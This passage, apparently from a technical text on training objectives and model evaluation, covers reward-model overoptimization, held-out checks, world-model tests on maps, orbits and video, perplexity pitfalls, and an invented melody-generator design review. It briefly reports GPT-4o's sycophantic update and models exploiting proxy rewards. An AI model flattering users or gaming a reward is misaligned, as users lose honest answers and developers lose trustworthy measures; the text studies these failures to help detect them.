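Paulus and colleagues kept log loss in the objective, while Jaques and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from one trained with log loss. The first method continues to train on recorded outputs, so the model still incurs a large loss if it stops producing a kind of output that people write. The second method needs no recorded outputs at this stage and works on any prompt, but it penalises lost variety less.

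Either anchor also preserves the original model's faults. One of Jaques and colleagues' three versions multiplied the original model's probabilities directly by the new network's preferences. Its melodies still contained sequences of repeated notes, and listeners liked them less than those of the other two versions.

#### Stopping before the peak has passed

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. If the finding holds more generally, where to stop matters more than whether to use a penalty or a limit.

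The right distance depends on the quality of the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats it as a function of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. A designer with a few thousand comparisons should expect an earlier peak than one with a million.

Neth recommends stopping when true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy, but notes that this requires noticing the fall, which may come late or have another cause. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model. If the constants in Gao and colleagues' formula stay the same, splitting a fixed distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold score. The gain comes from correcting the reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs, and ordinary noise in the reward remains.

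#### Scores with different weaknesses

Combining scores helps if they overrate different outputs. In the summary example, suppose a second score gives the repeated word 0 and agrees with the first on everything else. Using the lower of the two scores removes the fault, whereas averaging them only reduces the repeated word's reward from 3 to 1.5, which is still higher than the reward for an excellent summary. However, using the lower score will also reject good outputs that either score underrates.

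Several reward models trained on the same comparisons may share their errors, such as overrating long answers. Adding a fact check or a length limit helps more than adding another such model. Neth notes that even a large set of scores can omit something that nobody can measure.

#### One measure that training never touches

Lambert describes how Anthropic split its human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each. It optimised the language model against one reward model and used the other only to check whether their scores diverged. This exposes errors that come from the particular sample of comparisons, but not a bias that all the raters share, because both halves contain it.

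The held-back measure also becomes less reliable with use. If a designer uses it to pick the best of 100 checkpoints, the winner's score will be somewhat too high because the checkpoint was selected for that score. Keeping a second measure for a single final test avoids this.

OpenAI used measures besides the reward to evaluate the GPT-4o update before releasing it, but the trials with users favored the same agreeable answers as the thumbs-up ratings did. Expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

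## Testing the finished model on the task itself

A model with a low loss can still have faults, just as GPT-4o was sycophantic even though OpenAI's tests didn't detect it. To find out whether a model has a particular ability, a designer has to test it on tasks that require that ability and that it cannot do just by continuing familiar sequences.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no street map. The start and end points came from real taxi records. The researchers generated the routes between them in three ways: the shortest path, the shortest path after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, or a random walk.

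The models did very well by ordinary measures. Their top-ranked turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and 96 to 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of places were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers then had a program draw the streets implied by 6,400 journeys from the random-walk model. The program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not draw a journey without one. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into true routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

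They also forced detours by replacing the model's choice at each step, with a fixed probability, with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, while keeping the destination reachable. For the model trained on shortest paths, the share of valid routes fell from 99 per cent to 66 per cent when the detour probability was 1 per cent, and to 6 per cent when it was 10 per cent. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so a 1 per cent probability puts a detour in roughly a third of routes, and nearly all of those routes must have become invalid.

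Part of this may be drift, because shortest paths contain no wrong turns and a detour takes the model into a situation that its training data did not cover. The random-walk model had trained on many odd turns, and 97 per cent of its routes were valid even when random legal turns replaced half of its choices.

### Two tests from automata theory

Checking single turns can miss a bad map because many different positions allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a model that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

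Their own tests treat the city as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Here, each state is a pair of current intersection and destination, and the symbols are turns. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two states that really differ have some continuation, possibly many turns long, that is legal from one but not from the other.

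- Compression: two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: two routes lead to different states. The model should allow different continuations after each, and the differences should be the real ones.

A continuation counts as allowed if the model assigns every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. For distinction, precision is the share of the model's differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces.

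| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

A designer needs both tests. A model that always allowed every turn would score perfectly on the compression test but have zero recall, because it would never distinguish one position from another. The random-walk model distinguished different positions almost perfectly, but in half the cases it treated two routes to the same place as leading to different places.

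The results were similar for the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests, while one trained on artificially generated games did well. Models also learned the street map better from random walks than from efficient routes, so good examples of a task can be poor material for learning the structure behind it.

### More training, better maps

Teoh and colleagues repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. The table shows their results for three training methods. In the last column, random detours replaced 75 per cent of the model's turns.

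| Training | Legal next turn | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 65% | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 100% | 64% | 95% |
| Next internal state | 100% | 71% | 95% |

In the original experiment, the random-walk model scored 50 per cent for compression and 74 per cent with the same rate of detours. The two groups' models may differ in other ways, but part of the failure seems to have come from stopping training too early. Plain next-step training can produce a map good enough for a model to handle many detours. The star-graph models that memorised one large map are further evidence of this.

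Vafa and colleagues prove that a model reproduces the automaton exactly if, after every possible route, it allows all the legal next turns and no others. But in theory, a model that is only nearly perfect by this standard may still have a very wrong map. Every method in the table had a next-turn score of 100 per cent, so the score could not show which map was best.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

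In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts planets' positions has learned the physics that governs their motion. They trained a Transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

They then trained the model a little further to output the force of gravity on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should need few examples to learn this, but this model's answers were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the answers for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time in the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and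 velocities.

A further experiment on Othello suggests that such models learn only as much about the board as they need to predict the next legal move. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 classes with no built-in order, and after training it had only a rough representation of which classes were close together. Without accurate positions, it could not compute distances or forces. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates and squared error, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the model learned to correct its own errors.

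They then varied how many past positions the model received. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$

Here $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that receives only two positions has to work out this acceleration, but one that receives a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did.

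Both solutions appeared. With two positions, a linear formula could predict the force from the network's internal state with an $R^2$ of 0.999 (1 is perfect), and the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With a hundred positions, $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

The ellipse model made smaller errors over long predictions than the model with Newton's physics. Fitting ellipses works for compiling tables of planetary positions, but it fails for a spacecraft that fires its engines, so the designer has to know which new situations the model must handle. Liu and colleagues did not show that the Newtonian model could handle new situations, because they read its internal state without giving it new tasks. They also supplied some of the physics themselves when they set the limit of two positions.

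### Video models outside their training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models follow physical laws in simple simulated videos of moving balls. They used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a whole clip instead of predicting one frame after another, but the same question about the loss applies. Given three frames of a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model trained on the most data continued the motion with an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. The error rose to 0.427 for sizes and speeds outside the training range, and more data and larger models did not reliably reduce it.

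The models seemed to imitate the closest training example. In one experiment, the training videos contained only fast balls, moving left or right. When the first frames showed a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse direction. In another experiment, all the balls in training were red and all the squares were blue. When tested on red squares and blue balls, the model turned the squares into balls and the balls into squares in all 1,400 tests.

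Performance was much better when the test combined familiar parts in new ways. Kang and colleagues made scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, and tested the models on combinations missing from the training data. People judged 67 per cent of the videos physically implausible when training covered 6 combinations, but only 10 per cent when it covered 60. The larger training set also had ten times as many videos, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. SSIM, an automatic measure of similarity to the true video, rose only from 0.943 to 0.951, so a designer who relied on it would have seen little of the improvement.

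Commercial video models have since become far more convincing. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way consistent with gravity and momentum. The survey *World Models* (2026) still concludes that video models learn regularities that correlate with physics without enforcing physical laws.

Tests of such models have their own weaknesses. *WorldModelBench* (2025) marks each video pass or fail on five physical laws, including that solid objects don't pass through each other. A video in which nothing moves could pass all five, so a designer also has to check that the requested event happens. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall only because the prompt mentioned falling. A better prompt would describe a hand letting go of the apple and leave out what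 happens next.

### A second model as the judge of text

For open-ended text there is no street map or law of motion to check against. Researchers have often scored generated text by its perplexity under a second, already trained language model. This is different from perplexity on recorded text, because here the generator chooses the text. If $q$ is the generator and $p$ the judge, the expected log loss is

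$E_q[-\ln p(x)] = \text{entropy of } q + KL(q, p)$

This score is reverse KL without the entropy term that rewards variety, so a generator does best by always producing the single text to which the judge assigns the highest probability.

Repetition lowers the score even within one text, because the judge also gives repeated sentences a high probability. Suppose the judge's loss on ordinary text is 3 nats per token, a perplexity of 20. A text that repeats one ten-token sentence ten times might have a loss of 3 nats on each of the first ten tokens and 0.1 on each of the other ninety. Its average loss would be 0.39 nats, a perplexity of 1.5.

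#### How a rounding limit improved the scores

Several papers reported that masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over many rounds, could generate text with lower perplexity than left-to-right models. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced this advantage to a numerical error.

The sampling program drew each token by adding random noise to the log probability of every option and picking the highest total. The noise was $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the noise could never exceed about 16.6, which is too little for very improbable options to be picked.

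The limit mattered because each hidden position can also stay hidden, and in a run with thousands of rounds, that option has nearly all the probability in any one round, which leaves every token very improbable. Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the effect. When staying hidden is almost certain, a token with probability $\pi$ in that round keeps approximately a fraction $e^{-2^{-24}/\pi}$ of its proper chance. The table applies this approximation to the start of a run.

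| Model's probability for the token | Chance kept, 2,000 rounds | Chance kept, 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 30% | 0% |

The program therefore suppressed rare tokens, much as a lower temperature would, and more rounds made this worse. With 50,000 rounds, the perplexity fell below 15, and one sample was mostly the word "lane". The limit barely affects left-to-right models because they have no option for a token to stay hidden.

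Zheng and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing only the sampling code. Entropy here measures how varied the tokens within a text are.

| Sampling | Perplexity under the judge | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit imposed | 29 | 5.12 |

This comparison used only eight samples per row, but larger tests gave consistent results. With correct sampling, the diffusion models had a perplexity of about 100, compared with less than 40 for a left-to-right model with the same architecture and training data. The left-to-right model also had lower perplexity when the researchers varied the temperature to compare the models at equal entropy. Anyone who still reports this kind of perplexity should also report entropy.

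### What evaluators use instead

Many comparisons now rely on tasks with checkable answers. In *Diffusion Language Models*, Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion models on eight benchmarks, including reasoning, programming and translation. They used the same protocol for every model because earlier papers had differed in benchmarks, numbers of rounds and sampling settings. In *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the quality of generated text may reflect ability better than likelihood does. They have a particular reason to prefer judging the text, since their own model's likelihood can only be estimated. Benchmarks with checkable answers are weak evidence of ability on tasks without a right answer, such as writing a story.

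#### Comparing whole collections of text

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar texts. The score depends on how differently the two collections are distributed across the groups.

Suppose the human texts are split evenly between two groups, while all the generated texts fall into the first. The KL divergence of the human texts from the generated ones is then infinite, because the generator never produces the second kind. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each collection with mixtures of the two. An even mixture has 75 per cent of its texts in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. The KL divergence from this mixture is 0.14 nats for the human texts and 0.29 for the generated ones. MAUVE repeats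 the calculation for other mixtures and combines the results into a score, where 1 means no measured difference.

Unlike perplexity under a judge, MAUVE penalizes a loss of variety. But it ignores differences within a group, so an article with false dates may count the same as one with true dates. A program that reprinted its training texts would also score very well, like the lookup table of images that Theis and colleagues described. The evaluator also needs suitable human texts for comparison. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) avoided such measures in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* because they were steering models towards particular subjects, and collecting human texts on every subject and in every style would have been difficult and expensive.

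#### Language models and people as judges

Macocco and colleagues used a large language model as a judge to rate texts from 0 to 2, then rated 1,200 of the texts themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the judge and the people was 0.78 for whether the text was about the required subject, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. Agreement between people averaged 0.82 on 30 texts that all the human raters scored. Much of the disagreement about instructions arose because models asked to "explain a belief" often explained what a belief is, which the judge accepted and the people did not.

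The researchers also found that the type-token ratio tracked fluency better than perplexity did. The ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and it takes almost no computation. It detects repetition, but a random list of different words gets a perfect score.

Human judgement is usually the closest available measure of what users want, but it is slow, expensive and easy to misdirect. Listeners in the Tacotron experiments, for example, were asked about naturalness, and they rated versions that often skipped or repeated words about as natural as the others. A sentence with a missing word can still sound natural. It is better to ask people to do what users will do, such as follow the route or decide whether to keep the melody.

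### A design review of a melody generator

A design review can combine these checks before anyone gets attached to a model. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

#### The task in writing

A company wants to help composers finish melodies. The designer writes down the task: "Given two bars of melody and the chords for eight bars, suggest four ways to complete the melody, at least one of which a composer would keep. Do not copy existing melodies." Under this definition, a composer judges the output and the model gets four attempts.

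The planned model is a Transformer trained on next-step loss. Its data are 50,000 melodies with chords, written on a sixteenth-note grid.

#### Predicted faults and pass marks

Before training, the designer lists the ways a model could get a low loss and still fail, and writes a test for each. To check the tests, the designer runs them on real melodies and on deliberately bad generators, then sets each test's pass mark between the two results.

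| Predicted fault | What the test measures | Real melodies | Bad generator | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last step | Notes that start off the eighth-note beats | 8% | 50% | at most 12% |
| Ignores the chords | Melodies that fit their own chords better than another song's | 90% | 55% | at least 80% |
| Gets stuck | Melodies with the same bar three times in a row | 3% | 100% | at most 5% |
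| Copies training melodies | Melodies that share 12 notes in a row with one | 1% | 100% | at most 2% |
| Does not plan an ending | Melodies that end on the home note of the key | 85% | 14% | at least 75% |

The trial on bad generators has already exposed one useless test. The designer had planned to detect copying by counting bars in which no new note starts. A generator that holds each note with probability 0.75 at every step would have passed, because only 1 per cent of its bars (0.75^16) contain no new note. But it starts half its notes off the eighth-note beats, which real melodies seldom do, so counting those notes could reveal the copying.

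In the final test, composers judge completions of 400 openings. For each opening, a composer hears four, without knowing where they came from, and says whether any is worth keeping. When the completions are by music students, composers find at least one worth keeping for 74 per cent of openings. The model passes if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate lies above 50 per cent.

#### A good loss and a failing model

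The trained model has a loss of 1.80 nats per note on held-out melodies, compared with 3.20 for the best rule based on repeating the last step. It also passes the tests for copying and for getting stuck. But only 58 per cent of its melodies fit their own chords better than another song's, 49 per cent end on the home note, and composers would keep a completion for only 33 per cent of openings.

To find the cause, the designer computes the loss again with the chords of a different song. The loss rises only from 1.80 to 1.83, so the model hardly uses the chords. During training, the true earlier notes already reveal most of the harmony, so the chords add little. In free running, the model generates the earlier notes itself, and they need not fit the chords. Changing the temperature makes little difference, which suggests the decoding rule is not the cause.

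#### Choosing one change

The designer considers rewarding notes that belong to the current chord. A model could earn this reward by playing only the notes of each chord in turn, and the chord test would no longer be an independent check. Hiding some of the earlier notes during training would make the chords more useful to the model, but it needs those notes to develop the opening.

The designer changes the output order so that the model first generates a skeleton, which is the note on the first beat of each of the six missing bars, and then the full melody. A program can extract skeletons from the existing data. Notes a bar apart are poor predictors of each other, so the model has to predict them from the chords. It also has to generate a note for the last bar before it starts the full melody. But the tool can no longer improvise along with a musician when the length of the piece is unknown.

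#### The retest

The designer used the first results to choose the change, so the retest needs 400 new openings.

| Test | Pass mark | First model | Skeleton first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes off the eighth-note beats | at most 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Fits its own chords | at least 80% | 58% | 84% |
| Same bar three times | at most 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Shares 12 notes with a training melody | at most 2% | 1% | 1% |
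| Ends on the home note | at least 75% | 49% | 82% |
| Composer keeps a completion | interval above 50% | 33% | 57% (52 to 62) |

The new model passes, although its loss is slightly worse, at 1.84 nats per note for skeleton and melody together, compared with 1.80 for the first model. The two losses are comparable because the melody determines its skeleton, so the extra notes add no information. A designer who chose by loss would have kept the first model, which ignored the chords.

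The repeated-bar rate is now exactly at the limit. With 400 melodies, its standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the true rate could be 6 per cent. The designer should therefore keep counting repeated bars after the release.
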